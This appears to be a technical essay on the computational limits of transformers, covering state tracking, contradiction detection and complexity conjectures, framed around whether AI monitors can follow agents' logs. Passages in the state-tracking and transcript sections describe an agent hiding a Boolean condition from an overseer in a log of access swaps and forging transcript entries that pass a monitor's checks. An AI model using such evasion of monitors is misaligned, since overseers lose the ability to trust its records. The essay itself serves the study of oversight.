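Setting x₁ to false and x₂ to true gives the vector (1, 0, 0). Setting y₁ to true and y₂ to false gives (0, 1, 1). No position has a 1 in both vectors, so the combined assignment satisfies the formula. If y₁ is false instead, the second vector becomes (1, 1, 0). Both vectors then have a 1 in the first position, so the first clause fails.

Each half has N = 2^(n/2) assignments, with one vector for each. An N^(2−ε)-time algorithm would solve satisfiability in about 2^((1−ε/2)n) time, which SETH ruled out. Without SETH, this reasoning no longer shows that the document tasks are hard. It doesn't show that they are easy either, because the translation turns fast algorithms for orthogonal vectors into fast algorithms for satisfiability, but not the reverse. Fortnow points out that the consequences of ETH and SETH may still be true in general.

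Alman and Yu rely on the orthogonal vectors conjecture, which says that no algorithm can solve the orthogonal vectors problem in N^(2−ε) time once the vectors have length c·log N for a large enough c. Chukhin (2026), in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth*, reported in November that the conjecture was still open. The best known algorithm takes N^(2 − 1/O(log c)) time, which approaches N² as the vectors get longer. *Finding the Farthest in High Dimensions* (2026), from the same month, still uses a version of the conjecture as an assumption.

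Some direct evidence supports it. Chukhin proved, without relying on any unproved conjecture, that constant-depth circuits of AND and OR gates need at least N^(2−ε) gates to find an orthogonal pair if the vectors' length is a suitable power of log N. But these circuits have no majority gates, so the proof does not cover neural networks that add or average many numbers.

However, the orthogonal vectors conjecture has lost other support besides SETH. Some researchers had derived the hardness of orthogonal vectors, for somewhat longer vectors, from the Hyperclique Hypothesis, which Fischer refuted almost entirely with AI. *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT* proposes a replacement assumption about satisfiability that would again imply a quadratic barrier, for vectors slightly longer than (log N)². That assumption is so new that hardly anyone has had time to try to refute it. For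 now, the main reason to believe the conjecture is that nobody has found a faster algorithm, which is weak support after an autumn in which AI-generated algorithms refuted several similar conjectures.

Even so, a refutation might change little in practice. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted the hypothesis that finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero takes quadratic time. Its algorithm takes O(n^1.9992) time, which saves less than 2% on a list of a billion numbers, before constant factors. Gasarch suggests replacing the old hypothesis with a weaker one, that no algorithm beats n^1.5. A similar conjecture for orthogonal vectors would be enough to show that nearly linear models like Mamba cannot find the least similar documents in a long list. But it would not achieve Alman and Yu's goal of ruling out every faster-than-quadratic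 model.

One half of their argument holds even if the conjecture is false. They constructed a single attention unit, with a small network before and after it, that decides whether any pair of documents is more or less similar than a given threshold. Attention can therefore do these tasks, and the open question is whether a method that needs less computation can do them too.

### Limits that need no conjecture

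Another way to prove limits is communication complexity, which measures how many bits one part of a system must send to another to complete a task. Unlike circuit complexity, it has many unconditional lower bounds, because counting the bits sent is easier than ruling out every possible computation.

According to Chen and colleagues, Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024) used this method to show that one-layer transformers cannot compose two functions. For example, a text might list each employee's team, then the server each of n teams administers, and ask which server Ada's team administers. The model has to look up Ada's team in the first list and that team's server in the second.

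In a one-layer model, the last position forms its attention queries from the question alone, so they can't depend on which team Ada is on. In each head, the second table's tokens contribute a weighted sum of values, which is d numbers, and the sum of the weights, which is one more. With H heads and p bits per number, the last position receives at most H(d + 1)p bits from the second table. Those bits don't depend on the first table, because no information has passed between the two tables.

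Now edit the first table to put Ada in team 1, then team 2, and so on through all n teams. The bits from the second table stay the same throughout, yet the model has to name the right server each time. The bits must therefore encode the whole second table. If there are also n possible servers, the table has n entries of log₂ n bits each, so a model that always answers correctly must satisfy

H(d + 1)p ≥ n · log₂ n

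Under this bound, a layer of realistic size, with 96 heads of width 128 and 16-bit numbers, can pass on at most 198,144 bits. It must therefore fail on some tables once there are more than about 14,400 teams. But a second layer removes the limit, because the first layer can bring Ada's team to the last position and the second can then look up the server.

Extending the argument to more layers is hard because after one layer, a token's vector may already contain information from other tokens. Proving a strong unconditional bound for models in which every token can attend to every other, such as encoders (which read a whole text without generating any), would be a breakthrough in circuit complexity. Chen and colleagues avoided this obstacle by considering only decoders, the models that generate text, in which no token can attend to later ones.

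The proof treats the text as a row of blocks that pass messages in rounds, one per layer. In each round, a block can receive information only from earlier blocks, and at most 2Hdp bits for each token it contains.

The task is a chain of L lookups in tables that appear in the text in reverse order of use. A later block could otherwise shorten the chain by combining its own table with an earlier one in advance. To prevent this, most lookups also depend on a choice that the text reveals only at the end, and each table is much larger than the one that follows it. No block has room to store the results for every possible choice.

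At each layer, the proof uses a large set of possible contents for the earlier tables that all result in the same messages to the later blocks. After L layers, many versions of the first table in the text still produce the same output at the last position. Some of these versions require different answers, so the model must get at least one of them wrong.

The result applies to L lookups by a model with L layers, but only on texts far longer than any model reads. With Hdp at 1,000, the minimum text length rises from 10^768 tokens for two layers to 10^12,288 for three. The theorem therefore does not restrict any model in use, though it proves that depth matters, regardless of whether TC0 equals NC1. It does not extend to encoders, which can do these L lookups with a number of layers proportional to log L, so a monitor built as an encoder would not be subject to this limit.

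A more recent unconditional result applies to circuits of any depth. In early November 2026, Chukhin wrote that nobody had yet proved a faster-than-linear lower bound on circuit size for any problem in NP. On 24 November, OpenAI's paper on the exponent of matrix multiplication gave one for element distinctness, the problem of deciding whether all the words in a list are different. The paper's Lean proof covers a related kind of network. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) then proved in Lean that the bound carries over to ordinary circuits. For lists with n bits in total, circuits of two-input gates need at least a constant times n·(log n)^η gates, where η is a positive number whose value the proof does not give.

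This bound on the number of gates does not limit transformers, which have more than enough gates. Go Check Yourself also gives a circuit that compares every pair of words using at most 4n² gates. A transformer already computes a score for every pair of tokens in each layer. The comparisons can all run in parallel, and a single OR gate can combine the results, so element distinctness is in AC0 and needs very little depth.

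The new bound also does not help separate TC0 from NC1. The results of Allender and Koucký and of Chen and Tell require a bound for an NC1-complete problem, but the new bound is for a problem in AC0, which cannot be NC1-complete. The bound is also too small for Allender and Koucký's approach, since n·(log n)^η grows more slowly than n^(1+ε) for every ε > 0.

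## Can a model track a changing state without writing anything down?

The conditional limit on state tracking applies only to some kinds of state. If every entry in a log sets a value outright, a transformer can find the current value in one pass, however long the log is. If entries swap values among five or more accounts, the number of layers must grow with the log's length unless TC0 equals NC1.

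To make this precise, treat each log entry as an action, meaning a rule that turns any current state into a new state. With a starting state s₀ and actions a₁ to aₙ, the final state is

aₙ(… a₂(a₁(s₀)) …)

Two actions in a row have the same effect as some single action, so any block of consecutive entries does too. Tracking the state means composing all n actions into one and applying it to the starting state.

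### An access log with nine entries

Suppose that Ana, Ben, Cleo, Dan and Eve have accounts on a company's server, and none of them can read the customer database at first. An agent's log then reads:

1. Grant access to Ana.
2. Grant access to Ben.
3. Revoke Ana's access.
4. Grant access to Ana.
5. Revoke Ben's access.
6. Swap the access rights of Ana and Cleo.
7. Swap the access rights of Cleo and Dan.
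8. Swap the access rights of Ana and Ben.
9. Swap the access rights of Dan and Eve.

After entry 5, only Ana has access. To confirm that Ana has access, an overseer needs only the latest entry that grants or revokes it, which is entry 4. One attention head can find this entry by giving a high score to every entry that grants or revokes Ana's access, plus a small bonus that grows with position, so that the latest match gets the most attention. The model would need no extra layers to do this for a log of 5,000 grants and revocations.

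After entry 9, only Eve has access. Entry 6 moved it from Ana to Cleo, entry 7 from Cleo to Dan, and entry 9 from Dan to Eve. No entry grants Eve anything, so a search for grants would miss her. The latest entry that names her shows only that she now has whatever Dan had, which depends on what Cleo had before that. Order matters too, because swapping entries 6 and 7 would leave Cleo with access instead of Eve.

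Some questions about the whole log still need no composition:

| Question | Answer | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Did anyone revoke Ben's access? | Yes | Finding one entry |
| Whom did the latest grant name? | Ana | Finding the latest matching entry |
| Are there more swaps than grants? | Yes, 4 against 3 | Counting |
| How many accounts have access at the end? | One | Finding each account's latest grant or revocation, since the later swaps do not change the total |
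| Who has access at the end? | Eve | Composing the swaps |

A grant or revocation also ends a chain of swaps. If a tenth entry revoked Eve's access, the model could again determine whether she has access by retrieving one entry. A log with thousands of entries may therefore need very little composition.

Few agents swap access rights directly, but renaming folders has the same effect. Suppose an agent renames the folder "public" to "temp", then "private" to "public", and then "temp" to "private". The two folders have exchanged names, so anyone tracking a confidential file has to follow the renames in order.

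### Four kinds of update

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts state tracking into four levels, according to what an update can do:

| Update | In a program | In an agent's log | Is a fixed number of layers enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write once | let x = 4 | Give an account a permanent ID | Yes |
| Overwrite | x = 4, later x = 2 | Grant or revoke access | Yes |
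| Increment | x = x + 5, wrapping round at a maximum | Toggle a switch | Yes |
| Swap | x, y = y, x | Exchange two accounts' rights | Not for five or more accounts, unless TC0 = NC1 |

The answers in the last column assume precision that grows like log n and attention that splits evenly among the top-scoring positions.

The hierarchy relies on a theorem that Krohn and Rhodes proved in 1965. Any machine with a fixed number of states can be broken down into a cascade of simple parts, where each part's state controls what the next part does. The parts are memory cells that an input can reset, counters that wrap round at a prime number, and certain families of rearrangements, the smallest of which acts on five objects. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, used this theorem to prove that a fixed number of layers is enough for any solvable machine, meaning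 one that needs only memory cells and counters. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* gives a construction in which each memory cell takes one layer and each counter takes eight, and the same weights work for every input length.

A shell game with three cups shows how rearrangements can reduce to counting. If the cups sit in a ring, every rearrangement is a rotation by zero, one or two places, possibly followed by a flip that reverses the ring. Each flip reverses the direction of later rotations relative to the original order. One counter tracks whether the number of flips so far is odd, and another adds up the rotations modulo 3, subtracting those that come after an odd number of flips. Attention can compute each of these sums for all positions at once. Rearrangements of four cups also reduce to counting, with more counters, but rearrangements of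 five do not.

Some machines are easier to track than their number of states suggests. One example is an alert level that each log entry raises or lowers by one, but that cannot go below 1 or above some maximum. Liu and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer can track this level, however long the log is and however many levels there are. The transformer finds the last time the level hit its floor or ceiling and adds up the changes since then. In models they trained on this task, some attention heads did detect the nearest floor or ceiling.

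### Why five cups are enough for all of NC1

Barrington (1986), in *Bounded Width Branching Programs*, proved that rearrangements of five objects can encode every problem in NC1. His proof translates a circuit into a list of shuffles of five cups, each depending on a single input bit. The final position of a ball under one of the cups shows the circuit's output.

The translation builds a list of shuffles for each gate. If the gate outputs 1, its list must have the same net effect as a chosen cycle, which is a shuffle that, when repeated, moves a ball through all five positions before returning it to the start. If the gate outputs 0, the list must have no net effect.

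An input bit needs one shuffle, which applies the cycle if the bit is 1 and does nothing otherwise. The list for NOT A is a list that applies the reverse cycle when A is 1, followed by the cycle itself. The two cycles cancel if A is 1, and only the final one remains if A is 0.

For A AND B, choose two cycles P and Q and join four lists:

1. If A is 1, apply P.
2. If B is 1, apply Q.
3. If A is 1, undo P.
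4. If B is 1, undo Q.

If A is 0, steps 1 and 3 do nothing, so steps 2 and 4 cancel. If B is 0, steps 2 and 4 do nothing, so steps 1 and 3 cancel. If both are 1, all four steps take effect, and they need not cancel because the order of shuffles matters. Let P move a ball along 1→2→3→4→5→1, and let Q move it along 1→3→5→4→2→1. With all four steps in effect, a ball starting at position 1 goes to 2, then 1, then 5, then 3. Together, the steps move balls along 1→3→2→5→4→1. So a ball starting at position 1 ends at position 3 if A and B are both 1, and at position 1 otherwise.

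The result is again a cycle through all five positions. Renumbering the positions turns it into any other such cycle, so it can be used to build the next gate. OR gates can be built from AND and NOT, because A OR B equals NOT (NOT A AND NOT B). The list for an AND gate is about four times as long as the list for either of its inputs. A circuit of depth c·log₂ n therefore gives a list of about 4^(c·log₂ n) = n^(2c) shuffles, which is polynomial in n.

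The trick fails with three or four cups, because nesting "do P, do Q, undo P, undo Q" inside itself produces simpler and simpler shuffles. After at most three levels, the result leaves every cup where it started.

The theorem surprised researchers because such a machine remembers only one of five symbols at a time. Barrington compared it to a chimpanzee that knows a few symbols, sees one square of a tape at a time and follows a list of instructions. With five symbols, the machine can decide whether most of the squares are black using a list of polynomial length, which other researchers had conjectured was impossible.

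The theorem implies that an agent could hide any nested Boolean formula from an overseer in a log of swaps, so that Eve has access exactly when the formula is true. Ordinary logs are unlikely to contain one by accident.

### How many layers a log needs

Five-object tracking is no harder than NC1, because one can compose a log's entries in a tree instead of one at a time. Of the four swaps in the access log, entries 6 and 7 together pass Ana's rights to Dan, Dan's to Cleo and Cleo's to Ana. Entries 8 and 9 swap Ana's rights with Ben's and Dan's with Eve's. Neither calculation needs the other's result, so both can run at the same time. Combining the two results shows that Ana's rights go first to Dan, then to Eve.

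Each round halves the number of blocks, so n actions take about log₂ n rounds. A thousand swaps take 10 rounds and a million take 20. In a transformer, attention gives each position the net effect of the block just before its own, and the feed-forward network looks up the combined effect of the two blocks in a table. Five objects have 120 possible arrangements, so the table has 120 × 120 = 14,400 entries. Liu and colleagues proved that the method works for every machine with a fixed number of states.

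Merrill and Sabharwal worked out the cost for a more realistic transformer. Their construction handles n actions with 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers, where the brackets mean rounding up. They also ran their five-object experiment with 6 to 24 layers at a single width. The best models fit the line d = 4.8·log₂ n − 15.8, where d is the number of layers and n is again the furthest position with at least 95% accuracy. These two formulas give the following lengths:

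| Layers | Actions the construction can handle | Actions the fitted line predicts |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 16 | about 310 |
| 32 | 64 | about 1,000 |
| 80 | 262,144 | about 1 million |

Merrill and Sabharwal give figures of 107 tokens for 32 layers and 440,000 for 80, but these leave out the rounding. Their fitted values for 32 and 80 layers extrapolate beyond the models they trained. The models they did train handle much longer sequences than the construction does at the same depth, so the construction uses more layers than necessary.

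By the construction, 2,000 swaps need only 49 layers, and some open models, such as Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, have 80. The theorem about fixed depth therefore does not prevent a model of that size from following a log of ordinary length in one pass. With the same construction, a 32-layer monitor could follow only a much shorter log. Both estimates count each action as one token, but a real log entry takes several, and the model needs some layers to read them. More importantly, the trained models were trained only on this task, while a general-purpose monitor learns mostly from ordinary text.

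### What trained models do inside

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) looked for these methods inside trained transformers. They generated a million sequences of 100 rearrangements, for three objects and for five, and trained models to give the arrangement after every step. Most of their experiments used Pythia, a family of small open models.

Li and colleagues tested how information moves through the layers by running a model on two sequences that differed only in the first action, copying internal vectors from one run into the other, and checking whether the final answer changed. If a model updated the state one step at a time, information about the first action would move forward one position per layer. If it combined the actions in a tree, the distance would double with each layer. The trained models showed the doubling pattern. The researchers confirmed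 this with probes for the current arrangement, which could read the answer for sequences about twice as long with each further layer.

Some models worked out whether the overall rearrangement took an even or odd number of swaps, which rules out half of the 120 arrangements of five objects. They did this in early layers, with attention heads that focused on actions made up of an odd number of swaps, and used a tree for the rest of the computation. The order of the training data alone could determine which method a model learned.

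Models using either method were almost perfect up to about the length of their training sequences, then lost accuracy steeply. Those using the pure tree usually stayed accurate on longer sequences. Those using the shortcut tracked parity correctly on longer sequences than they did the full arrangement. Li and colleagues found no models that solved the three-object task by counting alone, although counting would have needed only a fixed number of layers for sequences of any length. The failures on long three-object sequences are therefore learnability limits.

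Pretrained models that have not been trained on such tasks work differently. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, gave language models short texts about seven boxes. Each text lists what is in each box, describes objects being put in, removed or moved, and ends with a phrase such as "Box 1 contains the". In CodeLlama-13B, probes at the last word predicted whether an object was in the box in question with nearly 90% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. Probes for the contents of all the boxes were less than 30% accurate, against about 12% for guessing. The model gathers the relevant entries once the text shows which box matters, rather than keeping a running record of the boxes.

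This works poorly for removals. When a text removes an object from a box, the model marks the object itself as removed, which makes it less likely to name that object for any box. The standard test cannot reveal the problem, because no two boxes contain the same kind of object. Tang and colleagues therefore wrote 300 new texts for each of three situations and measured how often the model wrongly left the object out:

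| Situation | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| The text removes an object from a box that never held it | 84% | 49% |
| Two boxes hold the same object and the text removes it from the other one | 56% | 27% |
| The text removes an object and later puts it into the box in question | 62% | 1% |

If an earlier entry in an access log revoked Ana's access to the payroll folder, the same habit could lead a model to leave that folder out of a list of what Ben can read, even though he has access to it. A monitor with this flaw would miss access that an overseer wants to know about.

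These tasks involve only overwriting and a few steps, so no theorem predicts the failure. Tang and colleagues also found that the model's vectors record which box the object left, but the model does not use this when it answers. Erasing the removal mark in a single layer brought back the missing object in about three quarters of the failures where two boxes held the same object. The erasure helped less when the text put an object back, because the model then also has to get the order of the entries right. Both models are older, and the larger one's much lower error rates suggest that scale or better training can reduce the problem.

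### StateBench

StateBench, the benchmark in *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, tests all four kinds of update on logs of up to 64,000 assignments. It starts from a log that mixes swaps with new values and rewrites that log for each easier level. For example, the overwriting version replaces each swap with the values the swap would have produced. All four versions have the same number of variables and assignments, so differences in scores come mainly from the kind of update. Each log appears in six formats, including program code, spreadsheet instructions and descriptions of people moving between rooms.

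The benchmark's first experiment used small models, with 275 million parameters each, trained on logs of 8 to 256 assignments. Transformers learned writing once and overwriting at those lengths, but did not fully learn swapping. At the easier levels, transformers without position information got worse as soon as logs exceeded the training length. Those with rotary position encoding, a common way to build the distance between tokens into attention, did not get worse until about ten times the training length. Recurrent models, which update a stored state token by token, did far better on long logs.

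The results for pretrained models were worse. Two models with 7 billion parameters, a transformer and a hybrid with recurrent layers, reached about 90% on overwriting. On swapping, no pretrained model beat chance at any length when choosing among five possible final states. Models also did much better when the updates were about "magic numbers" hidden in an essay than when the same updates were about spreadsheet cells.

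Four commercial models from September 2026, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, had to write out the final state. All four did well on writing once and overwriting, but on incrementing and swapping, their accuracy fell to chance once the input reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

Only some of these failures fit the theory. The small transformers had the most trouble with swapping, as the theorem suggests. But two other failures seem to come from training, because the theorem does not explain them. Pretrained models fail at swapping even on the shortest logs, although the tree method needs only 21 layers for 16 actions and models with 7 billion parameters commonly have about 32. The same updates are also harder in a spreadsheet, which a theorem about the structure of a task cannot explain.

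It is harder to tell whether architecture or training causes the failures at overwriting on long logs. A model that stores its numbers in a fixed number of bits cannot give every position in an arbitrarily long text a different score, so eventually it cannot always pick out the latest entry. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* reports that transformers with fixed precision everywhere except inside attention cannot handle every overwriting task at every length. However, the transformers without position information began to fail just beyond 256 assignments, and even a 16-bit number can take far more values than a log of that length has positions, so training is the likelier cause there too.

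The theorem does not explain the commercial models' failures either. A fixed-depth transformer can increment, yet these models failed at incrementing as they did at swapping. They are also reasoning models, which write out their steps, so a limit on single passes does not apply to them.

Most steps matter in both incrementing and swapping. In the benchmark's own measurements, the median share of steps at which changing a value could change the final result was about 75% for these two operations, but only 8% for the two easier levels. If any mistake spoiled the result, a model that made a mistake on one step in 1,000 would get a chain of 1,000 steps right only about 37% of the time.

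In real programs, the result can depend on almost every step or on hardly any. CruxEval, a collection of short Python functions, has many examples of both. A monitor's score on logs of grants and revocations is therefore a poor predictor of how well it can follow code.

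## Can a model check that many statements agree?

A transformer with a fixed number of layers can find two statements that contradict each other, even in a very long report. Other contradictions appear only when a reader combines many statements, and finding those takes more layers as the report grows, unless some complexity classes turn out to be equal. If the report includes every intermediate step, a single pass through a fixed number of layers is enough.

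| Kind of statement | Where a clash can appear | Is a fixed number of layers enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Claims and direct denials | Between two statements | Yes, and one attention head can do it |
| Claims that clash only in threes | Among three statements | Yes, if the layers are wide enough |
| "If A, then B" and "A or B" | Along a chain of any length | Not unless TC0 = NL |
| "If A and B, then C" | In a tree of conclusions | Not unless TC0 = P |
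| Any logical statement | Anywhere | Not unless TC0 = NP |

### Two statements, then three

A report might contain the lines "the backup ran on Monday" and "the backup did not run on Monday". We can give each claim its own number from 1 to 50, and give its denial 101 minus that number. If the first line is number 17, the second is number 84. Two statements contradict each other exactly when their numbers add up to 101.

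Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2023), in *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers*, proved that a single attention head can find every such pair of statement and denial, using vectors of only three numbers. For statements numbered x and y, the head's score is c·cos(2π(x + y)/M), where M is the target sum (here 101) and c is a large constant. The cosine is largest only when x + y is a multiple of M, so nearly all of a statement's attention goes to its denial. If the report contains no denial, the attention goes to a blank token added for this purpose. In real text, the model must also recognise when two differently worded sentences make the same claim, which may be harder.

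Comparing pairs is not always enough, as the clashing times of the backup, the migration and the tests showed. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (2026) gives another example, which we can turn into statements about an on-call rota:

1. Exactly one of Ana and Ben was on call.
2. Exactly one of Ben and Cleo was on call.
3. Exactly one of Cleo and Ana was on call.

Any two of these can be true together. But the first two imply that Ana and Cleo were either both on call or both off, which contradicts the third.

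To study clashes of this kind, Sanford and colleagues asked whether a list of N numbers contains three that add up to a multiple of M. They proved that one layer cannot always answer correctly if

m · p · H ≤ c · N / log log N

where H is the number of heads, m is the length of each head's vectors, p is the number of bits per number and c is a fixed constant. The layer's size must therefore grow almost in proportion to the list. An attention score depends on two positions at a time, so a number can find one partner easily but not two partners that fit only in combination. The proof uses communication complexity and does not give a value for c. Even if c were as large as 1, the bound would rule out a layer with 96 heads of width 128 and 16-bit numbers only for lists of more than about 850,000 numbers.

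The theorem covers a single layer. Sanford and colleagues conjecture that with more layers, the width, depth or precision must still grow as a power of N. Even if they are right, a model of fixed depth can check all the triples in parallel if it is wide enough.

The task also gets easier when numbers that belong together are close together in the text. If two of the three numbers are always adjacent, two layers are enough. The first adds neighbours, and the second looks for a number that completes the sum. If all three are within K positions of each other, one layer can find them with vectors whose length grows like K·log N. Sanford and colleagues suggest that ordinary language is mostly like this, since a subject, verb and object usually appear close together. This doesn't help an auditor when the three conflicting statements come from different documents.

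### Longer chains and trees

Statements of the form "if A, then B" or "A or B" can clash in chains of any length. Deciding whether a set of them is consistent is called 2-SAT. For example:

1. If the export ran, the firewall was open.
2. If the firewall was open, the alarm sounded.
3. If the alarm sounded, the export did not run.
4. Either the export or the retry ran.
5. If the retry ran, the export had run too.

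Statements 1 to 3 together imply that the export did not run, while statements 4 and 5 together imply that it did. The five statements therefore can't all be true, although any four of them can be true together.

*Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard test for such clashes. The test uses a network with two points for each fact, one for "true" and one for "false". Each statement adds one-way links for what it implies, so "A or B" adds a link from "not A" to B and another from "not B" to A. The statements are inconsistent exactly when some fact's "true" point has a path to its "false" point and another path leads back.

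Checking 2-SAT therefore means finding paths through one-way links, and the problem is NL-complete. As with swaps, a model can join short paths into longer ones, doubling the length each round. Statements about 64 facts give a network of 128 points, which takes seven rounds. This is the largest network that Merrill and Sabharwal's 32-layer construction can handle.

Rules with several conditions are harder. Suppose an investigator has these statements about an AI agent:

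1. The agent had a key.
2. The maintenance window was open.
3. The agent was connected to the internet.
4. If the agent had a key and the window was open, it could log in to the server.
5. If the window was open, the backup was available on the server.
6. If the agent could log in and the backup was available, it could read customer files.
7. The agent was never able to read customer files while connected to the internet.

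The first round of reasoning shows that the agent could log in and that the backup was available. The second shows that the agent could read customer files, which contradicts statements 3 and 7. Checking whether rules like these can all be true together, when each has any number of conditions but at most one conclusion, is called Horn satisfiability, and it is P-complete.

A model can apply all the rules in parallel within a round, so each round takes a fixed number of layers. But the number of rounds can grow with the number of rules. Joining short chains into longer ones generally does not work here, because a rule with two conditions yields nothing until both are met. A method that always needed only about log n rounds for n rules would give a similar shortcut for every problem in P, and most theorists doubt that such a method exists.

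Real rulebooks may contain many rules but few levels of nesting. *Compositional Reasoning with Transformers, RNNs, and Chain of Thought* (Yehudai, Amsel and Bruna, 2025) proves that a transformer with L − 1 layers can answer a question made up of smaller questions, such as a nested Boolean formula, if the nesting forms a tree of depth L. Each layer answers all the questions at the deepest remaining level at once. So a thousand rules nested three levels deep may need fewer layers than fifty rules that form one long chain of conclusions.

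If the statements are unrestricted, checking that they agree is hard for every known method. Suppose four engineers each worked one of three shifts, and a report contains six claims, one for each pair of engineers, that the two worked different shifts. The claims can't all be true, because there are more engineers than shifts. But any five of them can be true if the two engineers in the sixth shared a shift, so checking groups of five or fewer claims would find nothing wrong. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* uses this pattern to prove that arbitrarily large sets of statements can be consistent in every pair but inconsistent as a whole.

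Deciding whether three shifts are enough is NP-complete when there are hundreds of engineers and claims about only some of the pairs. No known algorithm solves every such case in polynomial time, so a model's failure on large cases does not by itself show that its architecture is at fault.

Checking a proposed solution is much easier. Given a rota, a reader can check each claim separately. In the 2-SAT and Horn examples, a short argument also proves that the statements clash, and a reader can check it line by line. For unrestricted statements, nobody knows whether a short proof of inconsistency always exists.

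### Checking a transcript

The same difference between finding and checking applies to state tracking. If TC0 and NC1 differ, no fixed-depth transformer can follow swaps of five cups for any number of steps in one pass. But suppose someone has written down the order of the balls after every swap:

| Step | Cups swapped | Order of the balls |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | A B C D E |
| 1 | 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
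| 2 | 2 and 4 | B D C A E |
| 3 | 4 and 5 | B D C E A |
| 4 | 1 and 3 | C D B E A |

To check step 3, a reader needs only the order after step 2, the swap, and the order after step 3. No check depends on the result of another, so a transformer can do all the checks at once. One layer copies the previous row's order into each row, and its feed-forward network looks up whether the swap gives the recorded result. With 120 possible orders and 10 possible swaps, the lookup table has 1,200 entries. The next layer checks whether any row has an error. Reading the text may take a few more layers, but checking a thousand swaps takes no more layers than checking four swaps.

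If the starting order is right, the final order can be wrong only if some row doesn't follow from the one before. Suppose someone wants to hide that ball A ended up under cup 5, and changes the last row to C D B A E. Step 4 now fails the check. Changing row 3 to B D C A E repairs step 4 but breaks step 3. Each repair moves the error one row back, and only falsifying a swap or the starting order removes it.

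This works for any computation that a transformer can carry out by writing down its steps. Kolaitis and Sengupta explain how a transformer can imitate a computer program this way. To choose the next step, the transformer adds up the program's earlier movements to find which memory cell the program has reached, then looks up what the program last wrote there. Each step needs only one forward pass.

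A text-generating transformer computes a prediction at every position in parallel, so one pass over a finished transcript can work out the correct next step at every point. A few more layers can compare these steps with the recorded ones. With transcripts of polynomial length, this method covers every problem in P, including 2-SAT and Horn satisfiability. A single-pass monitor could therefore verify computations that it could not carry out itself, although training would still have to find suitable weights.

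This depends on the transcript being complete. If it gives the order only after every eighth swap, the monitor has to combine eight swaps for each check, which takes three rounds of combining them in pairs. If it gives only the swaps and the final order, the monitor has to solve the original problem again. The monitor also has to check every step, because if one step is false and it checks a random tenth of them, it will miss the error nine times out of ten.

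The transcript must also match what happened. An agent might swap cups 4 and 5 but record a swap of cups 3 and 5, and the order that swap would have produced. Every row would follow from the one before, so the monitor would find no error. To catch this, an overseer needs evidence that the agent did not write, such as a log kept by the server.

### Tests with short sets of statements

Most tests of contradiction detection provide no transcript, so the model has to find the contradiction itself. Models that reason in writing have generally done much better on these tests. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) gave models 380 contradictory sets of statements about the relative positions of fictional places. GPT-4o recognised 15% of the contradictions and DeepSeek-V3 38%, while the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1, o1-mini and o4-mini recognised 58%, 91% and 99%.

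Es-sebbani and colleagues tested 2-SAT with cycles like the one in the export example. Every set in the results below was inconsistent, so a model that guessed at random would be right half the time:

| Model | 5 statements | 20 statements | 50 statements | 100 statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 100% | 97% | 82% | 77% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92% | 93% | 57% | 40% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 0% | 18% | 12% | 20% |

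The first two are reasoning models, so the theorems about single passes do not explain their decline. Some of it may come from answers that ran out of space, which the researchers counted as wrong. Llama called 88% of the inconsistent sets consistent, and it did worst on the shortest sets, so its failures do not look like a depth limit either.

Correct verdicts can also be misleading. For one type of consistent set with 50 statements, GPT-OSS-120B gave the right verdict every time, but when it had to say which facts were true and which false, its answer satisfied all the statements in only 8% of cases. Wording also affects accuracy, which fell by about 25 percentage points when Es-sebbani and colleagues had a language model rewrite the statements as short detective, spy or heist stories.

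A bias towards one answer makes many of these results hard to interpret. On the hard puzzles in *SATBench* (2025), models correctly classified 67% of the consistent sets but only 39% of the inconsistent ones. *SATBench* attributes this gap to the difficulty of proving inconsistency, which requires ruling out every solution, whereas proving consistency takes only one. That may be true, but a tendency to answer "consistent" would produce the same gap. *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (2026) addresses this problem by testing models on matched pairs, each with one consistent and one inconsistent formula.

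Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026), in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, found an even sharper contrast between following a chain of rules and detecting a contradiction. They tested sixteen open models on chains of up to 128 "if A, then B" rules, and on five-step chains in which another statement contradicted one of the links. All seven models without reasoning training got every 128-step chain right but detected almost none of the contradictions. The nine reasoning models detected between 7.5% and 72.5% of them.

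However, the correct answer was "True" for every uncontradicted chain and "Indeterminate" for every contradiction. A model that always answered "True" would score 100% on the chains and 0% on the contradictions. The prompt also did not tell models to answer "Indeterminate" when statements conflict, as Islam and colleagues acknowledge. In classical logic, contradictory premises imply every conclusion, so "True" is a defensible answer. The experiment therefore does not establish that these models can follow long chains, or that they cannot notice contradictions.

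Complexity class is a poor guide to difficulty at the sizes tested. *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 was nearly perfect on both 2-SAT and Horn satisfiability, though Horn satisfiability is P-complete. The other models did worse on 2-SAT when there was about one statement per fact, where random sets switch from mostly consistent to mostly inconsistent, but showed no clear pattern on Horn problems.

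### Tests with long documents

*LongBench Pro* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 models on documents of 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. Models averaged above 80 out of 100 on retrieving information and putting it in order, but below 49 on checking consistency and keeping track of long dialogues. The consistency tasks included finding contradictions, rule violations and spelling errors, so the score does not measure contradiction detection alone.

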